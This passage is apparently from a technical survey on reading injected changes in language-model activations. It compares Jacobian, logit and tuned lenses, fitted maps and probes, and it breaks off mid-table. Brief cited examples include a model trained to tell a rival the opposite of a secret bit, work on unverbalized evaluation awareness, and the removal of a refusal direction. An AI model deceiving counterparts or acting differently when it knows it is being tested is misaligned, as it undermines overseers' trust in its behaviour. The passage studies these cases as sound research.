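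In a real stream, the two numbers would probably differ slightly. Let s be the sum of the squared differences from the mean along one of the stream's main axes of variation. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along that axis by s/(s + λ). In the example, the relevant axis is (1, −1), along which the numbers differ. If s equals λ on this axis, the predicted effect of changing x₁ alone is about 0.25, and it approaches the true value of zero as s grows. Reducing λ also brings the prediction closer to zero, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that it lets the fit amplify directions with little variance, which can be mostly noise. Choosing λ by held-out error doesn't resolve this trade-off, because directions that hardly vary contribute little to that error.

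A regression can learn little about directions in which the recorded activations barely vary, however strongly the network responds to them. Those directions may be the ones an experimenter wants to inject. The steering vectors that Cai and colleagues trained lay mainly along directions of low variance. *How to track your tangent space* reports that much of the Jacobian lens's signal unexpectedly came from directions perpendicular to those in which recorded activations vary. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for arbitrarily little of the stream's variance.

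Even a causal test can miss the error. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed each from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence for the lens along directions in which the data vary, but removing a direction meant setting the stream's component along it to its average. In the copied-number example, the search would first find (1, 1), where the map is right. The component along the remaining direction, (1, −1), is always zero, so removing it would change nothing and the test would not detect the map's error.

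### When fitted maps and derivatives agree

A fitted map should match the Jacobian if the layers are close to linear over the range of the data, the residual stream varies enough in every direction to determine the weights, and the regularization penalty is small. The fit must also account for information arriving from other positions. A regression that uses only the same token's activations attributes the effect of that information to whichever of those activations correlate with it.

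For nonlinear layers, the fit can still match the average Jacobian if the stream is Gaussian. This follows from the Stein's lemma argument that Yan and colleagues applied to the Jacobian lens. Their derivation also assumes that every possible stream vector has nonzero probability density. The copied numbers violate this assumption even if each is Gaussian, because all the data lie on one line.

The fitted map sometimes predicts the effect of a change better than the derivative does. Suppose a layer outputs 0 when x is negative and 1 when it is positive, and the recorded values of x are −1 and 1 in equal numbers. The fitted slope is 0.5, and the derivative at either point is 0. Adding 0.5 to x = −1 has no effect on the output, as the derivative predicts. Adding 2 raises the output by 1, as the fitted slope predicts. The fitted map may therefore be more accurate than the Jacobian for an injection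 large enough to leave an activation plateau.

### Testing a map on injected vectors

The direct test is to multiply the fitted map by the injected vector and compare Av with the D measured in paired runs, on texts that the fit didn't use. The cosine between them shows whether the direction is right. The relative error, ‖D − Av‖ / ‖D‖, also checks the length, and a prediction of no change at all would score 1. Both numbers need baselines:

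| Alternative prediction | What it means if it does as well as Av |
|---|---|
| v itself | the identity readout is good enough |
| a random map applied to v | the fit has learned nothing useful about this injection |
| the average D of other injections | the layers turn different injections towards one common direction |

A good random map preserves the statistics of both layers and removes only the link between them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which fits maps between different models, makes one by shuffling the target vectors across prompts before fitting. Gangloff's fitted maps did better than the identity map for concept vectors built separately at each layer, but that experiment involved no injections.

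In the closest example, *Steering Awareness* fitted a linear map to data from injections. It trained Gemma 2 9B to report injected concepts, then injected concept vectors v at layer 28 and measured the resulting difference D at layer 41. It fitted D ≈ Av + b on 140 concepts. On 28 other concepts, the predictions had a cosine of 0.85 with the measured differences. Predicting D by rescaling v gave a cosine of 0.44, and predicting the same vector for every concept gave 0.31.

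The last baseline's cosine of 0.31 looks too low. The same paper reports that the average difference at layer 41 had a cosine of about 0.75 with the differences for held-out concepts, and that average is the best constant prediction under squared error. The 0.31 may come from using the full map's b without refitting it. If so, most of the 0.85 reflects a direction that all the injections share, and the matrix adds a moderate improvement.

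The experimenters also injected the predicted difference directly at layer 41. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after a real injection at layer 28. Injecting the original v at layer 41 gave 0.326 and random noise gave 0.309, both below the unaltered run. The prediction was therefore good enough to reproduce this behaviour. The experimenters did not inject the average difference, which would have shown whether the concept-specific part was needed.

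A map like this one may not hold for other kinds of vector. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so 140 examples leave most of A undetermined, and a standard least-squares solution gives no weight to directions outside their span. The map also depends on the model's training. One fitted to the model before fine-tuning predicted that model's differences with a cosine of 0.79, but injecting its predictions into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection.

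## Linear probes trained at each later layer

Training a linear probe at each layer lets an experimenter follow one property, such as how happy a story is, without mapping the whole residual stream from layer to layer. Probes require labelled examples but not a vocabulary token that names the property.

### The procedure

1. Run the unaltered model on labelled texts and record the stream at every reading layer, at the same kind of position where the change will be read.
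2. Train a separate probe at each layer to predict the label, and test it on other texts.
3. Freeze the probes.
4. Run the pair on new prompts and apply each layer's probe to both streams.
5. Plot the altered score minus the unaltered score against depth.

For a probe with weights w(m), the difference in scores is w(m)·D(m, t). If the probe converts its score into a probability, the subtraction should come before the conversion, because the same change in score moves a probability near 0.99 much less than one near 0.5.

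Training a separate probe at each layer makes it possible to track a property whose direction changes between layers. In the earlier rotation example, the identity readout gave 1, 0.9 and −0.63 even though the change was growing. If the layers rotate the property's direction in the same way as the change, probes of length 1 would point along (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96). They would read 1, 1.5 and 2.25, which are the true lengths of the change.

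Real probes also differ in scale, since their weights depend on how far apart the classes lie at each layer and on the regularization. To compare layers, the experimenter can divide by the natural gap between the classes:

calibrated change = w(m)·D(m, t) / w(m)·(μ₁(m) − μ₀(m))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average streams of the two classes on held-out texts. A value of 1 means that the injection moved the score by as much as the gap between the two classes' average scores. If the raw change rises from 2 at layer 10 to 3 at layer 20 while the gap grows from 4 to 12, the calibrated change falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For a property measured as a number, the slope of the score against the true value replaces the gap.

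The size of the injection can follow the same principle. In one control, Shih and colleagues scale the steering vector to match the size of the natural difference in activations between a correct prompt and a shuffled one.

### Tracking a progress signal in a diffusion model

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Rulli and colleagues followed this procedure in LLaDA-1.5, a 32-layer diffusion language model. Each nonlinear probe estimated the fraction of the response already filled in from a single token's residual stream. R² was above 0.5 at every layer, though somewhat lower near the first and last layers.

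To build the injection, they sorted recorded streams into 100 bins by progress and averaged each bin at each layer. At layer 6, they subtracted the current bin's average from every token's stream and added a target bin's average. At each later layer, they averaged the change in the probe's estimate over tokens, took the absolute value of that average, and then averaged these values over the rounds of writing.

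The estimates had largely recovered by the final blocks, except when the target was bin 100, which represents a finished text. Injecting that target in an early round could cause a deviation that lasted until layer 31, but in later rounds the deviation disappeared within a few layers. Part of this difference may reflect the size of the injection, because a nearly finished text is already close to bin 100.

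They conclude that the model recomputes its progress several times across its layers, so it can correct an early error. The effect on the output partly supports this. Shifting the signal towards completion at layer 29 made the model more confident and changed its output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as random vectors of the same length did. Shifts in shallow layers mostly had no more effect than random vectors.

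### Whether the layers corrected the change

Part of the change could instead survive in directions that the probes don't measure. In LLaDA, the progress vectors at layer 32 are nearly orthogonal to those at other layers, so the probes there would barely detect a surviving copy of v. This objection is weaker for the layers just before layer 32, because most layers up to 31 represent progress along similar directions, and their probes should detect an intact copy.

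But an injected change that is carried forward intact could still affect the probe readings less at later layers if the natural signal grows. Suppose the gap between early and late progress grows from 2 to 20 while the injected change keeps a length of 2. The estimate would then move a tenth as far, even though no block had cancelled any of the change. Reporting the length of D with the natural gap would distinguish this dilution from active correction.

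Weaker probes also understate changes. When a least-squares estimator can't predict a value well, its estimates stay close to the average. With an R² of 0.5, even the best possible estimate rises by only about 0.2, on average, when the true value rises by 0.4. Linear probes would have been worse here, because Rulli and colleagues found that theirs did no better in the last layers than always predicting the average progress. Almost any injection would have seemed to disappear.

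Averaging over tokens before taking the absolute value can also hide changes, because a rise at some tokens cancels a fall at others. Still, the weak effect on the output suggests that the early shift stopped mattering, though it is unclear whether later blocks removed it or outweighed it.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report a similar disappearance in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes to predict how the model would rate a story for emotions such as happiness and sadness, then injected the happiness probe's weights. When they injected at one layer, the happiness scores rose but returned to normal within a few layers, and the model's ratings didn't change. When they injected at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect reached the output.

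The researchers attribute the disappearance to self-repair by later layers. However, a vector made from the difference between class averages worked at a single layer, and a general repair mechanism should have removed its effect too. A simpler explanation is that the probe's weights contained little that later layers use. Injecting a probe's weights always raises that probe's score, so the initial rise doesn't show that the model received a happiness signal. A difference in the lengths of the two vectors could also have contributed.

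### Directions that are readable but unused

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can come to rely on directions that the model ignores. Along each of the stream's main axes of variation, a regression probe has the weight

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the label has a variance of 1. An informative axis with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 when λ is zero. An unrelated axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically has a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance. Dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than twice that of the informative axis. With λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.22 and 0.00009.

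Activations on natural text hardly vary along one axis, so the weak penalty does little harm there. But an injected vector can have a sizeable component along that axis, and the probe's score then changes sharply for reasons unrelated to the property the probe was trained to detect.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. At layer 8, they replaced the component of one person's activation along a probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. They also trained a direction on the effect of these swaps instead of on predicting the label.

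| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| trained on the effect of swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The error without any swap was also 13.7, so the most accurate probe had found a direction with essentially no effect. Testing on new people revealed the problem, because the probe's reading error rose to 0.38. But in a toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate on held-out data than the ridge probe, and its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

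They therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy. A tracking study should make this choice using different interventions from the ones it tracks, or the choice could favour the expected result. The evidence comes from one language model and from regression probes, while many probes are classifiers.

Whichever probe the experimenter uses, removing its direction tests whether the model depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this at layer 20 of a model and changed its behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing random SAE features changed 0.7%. The control would be stricter if it removed random directions carrying as much of the stream as the probe's direction does. For a property that needs several directions, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses

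h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span what the probe reads.

In a paired run, removing only the change is better, which is done by subtracting U Uᵀ D from the altered stream. This returns the stream's components along the probe's directions to their unaltered values and leaves the prompt's own content in place. If the effect on the output shrinks, at least part of it passed through those directions. If the effect doesn't shrink, the model may not use those directions, or it may carry the same information elsewhere.

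A low probe score can be just as misleading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well at those positions, but replacing the activations had no effect.

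### Correlated cues

A probe can also learn a feature that only correlates with its label. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a Gemma-2-9B model learned to tell an ally a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. In the conversations with allies, the true bit is always the required answer, so a probe trained on them could learn either one.

Jayabahu tested the probes on conversations with rivals and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with bit 1 above one with bit 0. Probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 1.000 at some earlier layers but 0.006 at the last, where they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 from layer 4 to the end, so the true bit was still readable. The late ally-trained probes probably scored low because they had learned to follow the required answer,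 not because the model had reversed its representation of the true bit.

In a paired run, such a probe would respond to an injection that changed the answer but not the stored fact. The remedy is to include training examples where the two cues disagree. Jayabahu's mixed probes were also trained on about twice as many examples, so separating the cues may not explain all of the improvement.

Freezing the probes matters because, if each half of a paired run had its own probe, the difference in scores could come from the probes alone. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same conversations. For one prompt, the new and frozen probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but their AUROCs on rival conversations were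 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

This problem affects every comparison between layers, because each layer needs its own probe. The experimenter can at least train several probes per layer and check whether their readings of D agree. A regularized linear probe has only one solution for a given dataset, so each probe must be trained on a different sample of the texts. Nonlinear probes should also start from different random seeds.

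### Unnatural states and changes in length

The probes learn from natural activations, but an injection may produce a state that no text would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three units that feed a decision between classes A and B. The network answers A if any of them is active. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input activates only that unit, and the answer changes to A.

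A ridge probe trained on the natural activations of these three units would give the third unit a weight of zero. The probe's output would therefore not change, even though the injection had reversed the network's answer.

Grant and colleagues detect unnatural states by comparing the distance between altered and natural activations with the distance between two natural samples. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler check on Gemma 3, based on cosines and lengths. Its altered streams had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For most pairs of natural streams, the cosine was at least 0.997 and the ratio of lengths was 0.90 to 1.11. Such high cosines between natural streams suggest that all the streams share one large component, which could mask an unusual change in the other components. Subtracting the average stream before taking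 cosines makes the check more sensitive.

Normalisation removes a change in the residual stream's length before the next block processes it, but the change can still affect a probe that reads the unnormalised stream. For example, if a probe has weights of (1, 0), doubling a stream of (3, 4) raises its score from 3 to 6. If rescaling the altered stream to its original length removes the effect, the probe was responding only to length.

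### Baselines for the curve

A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in arbitrary labels, so its accuracy needs a baseline from probes trained on shuffled labels. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for five categories reached about 0.29 accuracy with shuffled labels, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. The probes trained on shuffled labels can also be applied to D in the paired run. If their calibrated scores change as much as the real probe's, the real labels contributed nothing to the result.

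The random injections recommended earlier show how much an arbitrary disturbance changes each probe's reading. If the curve for v stays within the range of the random curves, it is not evidence that the property itself has changed. The random curves are especially useful late in the network, where a small but steady reading could otherwise be mistaken for a remnant of v.

### The gap between probes and the logit lens

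Probes often detect an answer many layers before the logit lens does. Billa measured this in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B with prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". At each layer, a small nonlinear network adjusted the stream before it passed through the model's unembedding. For these sequences, the adjusted stream gave the right next token 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens was never right before layer 18, and its accuracy peaked at 71% at layer 24.

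Billa attributes the gap to information the model holds in a nonlinear form. But the added network has about 2.4 million weights and might itself learn that Thursday follows Wednesday. The 91% therefore shows that the answer can be computed from the stream at layer 5, though the model may not have computed it yet.

Linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, which seems to contradict a nonlinear encoding. Billa's explanation is that almost any two groups can be separated in 2,304 dimensions. Unequal group sizes may also matter. In the sequence task, the steering experiment targeted the answer "November", which was correct for only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probes separated those 10 prompts from the rest, always choosing "not November" would have been 98% accurate.

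Linear probe accuracy poorly predicted which layers steering would work at. Adding the November vector at layer 24 raised the probability of the "November" token by 0.35. The increase was 0.004 at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and zero at the middle layer. Across five families of prompts, logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the steering effect. Much of this correlation arose because both increased with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for layer.

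The gap doesn't show that early steering must fail. The reasoning vectors of Cai and colleagues, for example, worked well from low and middle layers. In Billa's own test on a 16-layer Llama model, subtracting a refusal direction was effective from the middle layers onwards.

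## How the readouts compare and which to choose

On the prompt that required a model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first, while the Jacobian lens ranked "Mars" first for a stretch of layers. In those layers, the tuned lens is better for predicting the output and the Jacobian lens for recovering the unspoken step. Neither ranking measures how far a vector injected along the Mars direction would move the stream ten layers later.

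The winner of any comparison therefore depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | What the experimenter measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a concept | how highly the readout ranks an intermediate step that the experimenter already knows | readouts that don't favour the next token |
| Causal effect | how much the output changes when the experimenter removes or swaps the direction that the readout supplies | readouts built from derivatives |
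| Predicting the output | how closely the readout matches the model's final probabilities | readouts trained on those probabilities |
| Predicting the difference vector | how closely a prediction matches D in a paired run | for small changes, the prompt's own Jacobian |

A study of propagation depends most on the fourth yardstick, but the published head-to-head comparisons mostly use the first three.

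### Three lenses on the same prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the text nor the same as the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, prompts in other languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming verse, misspelled words, and passages that suggest a theme without naming it.

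The researchers applied each lens at one chosen position and checked whether the concept appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first. If k ran from 1 to 100, a lens whose best rank for every concept was 10 would score 0.5.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and suggestive passages, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the verse and the passages, where the next token was only a line break or a full stop.

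Two further tests measured causal effect. In the first, the researchers removed the stream's component along the concept's vector and used KL divergence to measure how much the output changed. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. In the second, they swapped one concept for another. In all three model sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors produced the answer that matched the new concept more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

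The swap result is more convincing than the removal result. Removing a vector tends to disturb the output more when more of the stream lies along it, whatever the vector represents, so the divergence may have doubled partly because the edit was larger. A swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular new answer, which a merely disruptive edit would rarely produce.

The order reversed on next-token prediction. The tuned lens matched the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, because they did not design their lens to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but the recovery test has a similar bias in the other direction, because it counts only concepts that differ from the output and so disadvantages a lens trained to predict the output.

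Gurnee and colleagues also invented one of the three methods, chose the prompts and ran the tests on their own company's models. They released the prompts, however, and an independent online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reports results on another model. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens there on all six sets of prompts, scoring 0.781 to the logit lens's 0.432 on misspelled words.

### Where the lenses agree

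The same paper compares the lenses at each layer by measuring the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same token and how often they give the same top token.

| Share of depth | Direction of the vectors | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | logit and tuned lenses at a cosine of about 0.9; J-lens nearly at right angles to both | no two lenses agree, and none is meaningful |
| about 38–58% | J-lens and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | top tokens still differ; the J-lens begins to recover concepts that the logit lens misses |
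| about 62–92% | J-lens and logit lens increasingly similar | J-lens and logit lens converge; the tuned lens still gives the eventual output |
| last few layers | all close to 1 | all three give the next token |

At a cosine of 0.7, only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so the readings can still differ in the second band.

For reading a difference vector, the choice between these two lenses probably matters most in that band. In later layers, the logit lens gives much the same words as the other lens and needs no fitting.

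These boundaries come from Anthropic's models and won't hold everywhere. In one example from Wang and Reid, using the looped model Huginn-0125, the logit lens already gave the right word at every layer, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more.

### An outside review and a partial replication

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens and takes little enough compute to use instead. Anthropic invited his commentary on the paper, along with one from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

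Nanda also offers a narrower explanation of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" even though that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that counts effects on later tokens can detect this, while the logit lens shows only what the model would say immediately. Nanda reads the paper's tests as showing that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present token beat the logit lens only mildly. The paper describes its versions as performing fairly consistently, so it and Nanda differ on how much including later tokens matters.

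If Nanda is right, the Jacobian lens has a real advantage over the logit lens when an injection has to influence a later token, but its advantage in late layers may be small when the experimenter injects at the final token and measures only the next word. Nanda adds that the tests probably understate the Jacobian lens's benefit in earlier layers, because they score each lens by its best layer and most concepts are still present late in the network, where the logit lens works well.

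Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, then fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts and wrote new test questions for it.

| Prompt set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| other languages | replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| misspelled words | replicated |
| suggestive passages | low scores, but Nanda counts them as a success because related words ranked well above others |
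| multi-step questions | swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| verse | failed |
| arithmetic | failed |

The result on multi-step questions may come from the kind of overlap discussed earlier between "spider" and "8". If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping France for another country also changes the answer directly. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The failures on verse and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the experiment or from a less capable model, but the original lead was large on both sets. Most of the evidence for a causal advantage still comes from Anthropic's models, although the reading advantage has now appeared in other models too.

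### What a failure on GPT-2 can show

Another independent replication found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and at the remaining layer the two were one rank apart. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

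This result conflicts with the original paper less than it seems to. Next-token prediction is the only measure on which Gurnee and colleagues also ranked their lens last. The GPT-2 tests did not cover intermediate concepts that do not appear in the model's output, which the lens was built to find.

A second test, closer to the lens's purpose, scored the tokens one to five places further on. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave them log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, or probabilities thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 nats at the first of these tokens to 7.3 at the fifth. It was smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the replication describes it as widening with model size.

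The second test counts against the lens, but the result is hard to interpret because many of the scored tokens must have been commas and common function words. There is little reason to expect a lens that picks out concepts to favour those tokens.

A better lens also has little to correct in GPT-2. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank for the next token stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. A model this small can probably do little multi-step reasoning in a single pass, so there may be few unstated intermediate steps to recover. The replication still shows that the Jacobian lens is not a safe default for every model. Experimenters should compare it with the logit lens on the model they are studying before relying on it.

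The fit was also sensitive to which positions were included. Excluding the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, evidently because a few unusual positions had distorted the average.

Two of the replication's findings apply to any vocabulary readout. The first is that much of the apparent success of both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens came from favouring common tokens. GPT-2's output step adds to each token's score its own constant, which had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without this constant, the next token's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. In a paired run, the constant cancels when the experimenter subtracts raw scores, but it still affects any comparison of ranks.

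The second concerns the stream's outlier dimensions. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's weights, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving weights belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Counting distinct top tokens across unrelated prompts is a quick check for this failure.

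A related error can occur in current models. *An exploration of the j lens*, an unfinished analysis of Gemma-4-31B, ranked directions by how far they moved the final stream. A few appeared to dominate, but injecting them did very little. Gemma's final normalisation shrinks some entries about 30 times more than others. A change of length 3 along an entry scaled by 1/30 contributes only 0.1 to what the unembedding receives, while a change of length 1 along an unscaled entry contributes 1. The length of D at the last layer can therefore mislead unless the experimenter applies these scaling factors first or also reports the KL divergence.

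### Comparisons that include probes

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* compares both kinds of lens with a linear probe in Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The researchers combined 25 facts with five ways of inserting a falsehood into the prompt. On 29 of the model's wrong answers, they tested whether each method could still find the truth inside the model. A lens succeeded if the correct name reached its top ten tokens between layers 19 and 29. The probe was trained on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones.

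| Method | Truth found | Comparison with the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 of 29 | – |
| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | p = 0.125 |
| Probe at layer 28, inside the lenses' band | 14 of 29 | p = 0.013 |
| Probe at layer 10, where it was most accurate | 18 of 29 | p = 0.118 |

Only the gap between the Jacobian lens and the late probe is larger than chance would easily explain. Even that gap compares different tasks, because the researchers specified which name to look for with the lens, while the probe was used to detect whether a premise was false without being given the answer.

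The study also gives no false-positive rate for the lenses, because they produce ranks instead of verdicts. The probe wrongly flagged 5 of 20 true premises at layer 28 and 4 of 20 at layer 10. At 16% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens listed competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, which suggests that a wrong but plausible name could also reach the top ten. Counting how often that happens would provide a baseline for the 25 successes.

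The study's removal experiment, mentioned in the first section, showed a larger difference between the methods. Removing the J-lens direction of the planted false name restored 11 of 25 answers, while removing the probe's direction restored none. Removing the true name's direction changed 12 outputs but corrected none, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce a correction. Removing the probe's direction changed 3 outputs, fewer than the 7 changed by removing a random direction.

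This is good evidence that the probe's direction had little influence on the output between layers 19 and 29, the only layers where the researchers removed it. But the probe was about 61% accurate there, compared with 77% at layer 10, so removing the direction earlier might have had more effect.

In the Minerva experiment, the logit lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens. Removing the logit lens's direction for the false name restored the truth in 12 cases, and removing the Jacobian lens's direction restored it in 13. These counts come from an automatic check that counts slightly more corrections than the human annotators did. Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for intervention, and this result is a counterexample for the logit lens. It may still be consistent with the doubled effect that Gurnee and colleagues measured, because the experiment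 edited layers at 61% to 94% of the model's depth, almost exactly the band where they found the two lenses converging.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar split between what a probe measures and what drives the output. It traced which parts of a model's computation feed a probe's score and which feed the next token, then removed each group. For the concept of reasoning, removing the parts that feed only the probe changed none of the outputs, while removing the parts that feed only the next token changed 92% of them and left the probe's score almost unchanged. The second group was about four times as large, so some of the difference may come from removing more of the network.

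The same study notes that a probe can be accurate at a layer simply because the stream still carries what much earlier layers wrote. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show when the model computed something, but it may show how early the information was available.

The evaluation of the R-lens used probes in this way. Linear probes were trained to distinguish ten concepts in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and the first layer where accuracy reached 99% served as a rough limit on how early any lens could detect the concept. The R-lens came closer to this limit than the Jacobian lens, and for landmarks it detected the concept at an earlier layer than the probe did.

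The limit is only approximate, as the developers acknowledge, since a lens can beat it. A probe that separates ten athletes also has an easier task, because it can rely on their names in the prompt, while the lens has to produce "basketball". But the probe has to meet a stricter standard, 99% accuracy rather than a place in the top ten. It is therefore hard to compare directly the layers where probes and lenses first succeed, though the comparison between the two lenses is fair.

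### Testing all the readouts on one injection

No published study appears to have injected a known change and scored identity readouts, Jacobians and probes on the same runs. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and, at layer 0, added a vector to every token of one sentence. The vector was four times as long as a typical stream vector at that layer. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. On the same runs, they used a linear probe to predict the answer from the final token's stream at layer 24.

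| State of the model | Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 37.2% | not given |
| after 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe could locate the change almost perfectly while the model could not report it at all. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 11.3%, so even random weights carried some of the signal forward. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use the change. The model's own accuracy also depended on the source layer, falling to 37.7% when the change was injected at layer 6.

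Rubin and colleagues trained their probe to find where a change entered, not what it meant, and did not include an identity or Jacobian readout. Wang and Reid injected concepts at several strengths and recorded how highly each one ranked in the model's answer. They injected along Jacobian-lens directions, so using their runs to rank the readouts would favour the Jacobian lens.

A fair comparison could combine the precautions from earlier sections as follows.

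1. Choose several properties that have both a one-token name and labelled examples, so that vocabulary lenses and probes can both read them.
2. Build each injected vector v from differences between average streams. Do not use a J-lens vector or a probe's weights. Fit the readouts on a second set of texts and run the pairs on a third.
3. Inject v once, at one layer and position, at five or more sizes. Repeat with random vectors and with vectors built from shuffled labels.
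4. At each reading layer, predict D in four ways: v itself, the prompt's own Jacobian times v, a Jacobian averaged over prompts times v, and a fitted map times v. Score each prediction by its cosine with D and by its relative error, as in the test of fitted maps.
5. Take the single number that each lens or probe gives for D. On half of the injections, learn how that number relates to the measured change in the output. Use the relation to predict the output change on the other half.
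6. Remove from the altered stream only the part of D that lies along each readout's direction, and measure how much of the effect on the output disappears. Compare this with removing a part of the same length along a random direction.

Step 4 leaves out linear probes because they predict a single property instead of a whole vector. Steps 5 and 6 put all the readouts on the same scale.

The rotation example from the section on identity readouts shows how the scoring works. Two layers after the source, D is (−0.63, 2.16), while the identity readout predicts (1, 0). Its relative error is 1.20, worse than the score of 1 for predicting no change. The Jacobian has no error because the layers in the example are linear.

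For step 6, suppose an injection raises a token's score by 4. If the rise is still 3.8 after the experimenter removes the part along the probe's direction, that part accounted for 5% of the effect. If removing the part along the J-lens direction instead leaves a rise of 1.5, that part accounted for about 63%. Each percentage means little until the experimenter subtracts the percentage that the matched random removal gives.

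Injections large enough to leave an activation plateau would be the most informative, because the prompt's own Jacobian is almost by definition the most accurate readout for the smallest injections.

The experimenter should also fix every free choice before seeing the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested, took its range of layers from earlier work for this reason. It still scored 22 readouts, based on different word lists, at 11 positions. The best of these 242 combinations can look impressive by chance.

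### Choosing a readout

Until someone runs such a test, the choice has to rest on the question and each method's known weaknesses. The paired run always comes first, because the length of D and the KL divergence show whether there is a change to explain. After that, it makes sense to start with the least compute-intensive readout that fits the question and to switch to another only if it shows signs of failing.

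Readouts differ widely in how long they take to fit. According to the Minerva study, a probe takes seconds on a CPU and a Jacobian lens takes hours on a GPU. A Jacobian lens is still practical for large models if the experimenter uses few prompts. Nanda's group fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs.

| Question | Readout | Cost | Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
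|---|---|---|---|---|
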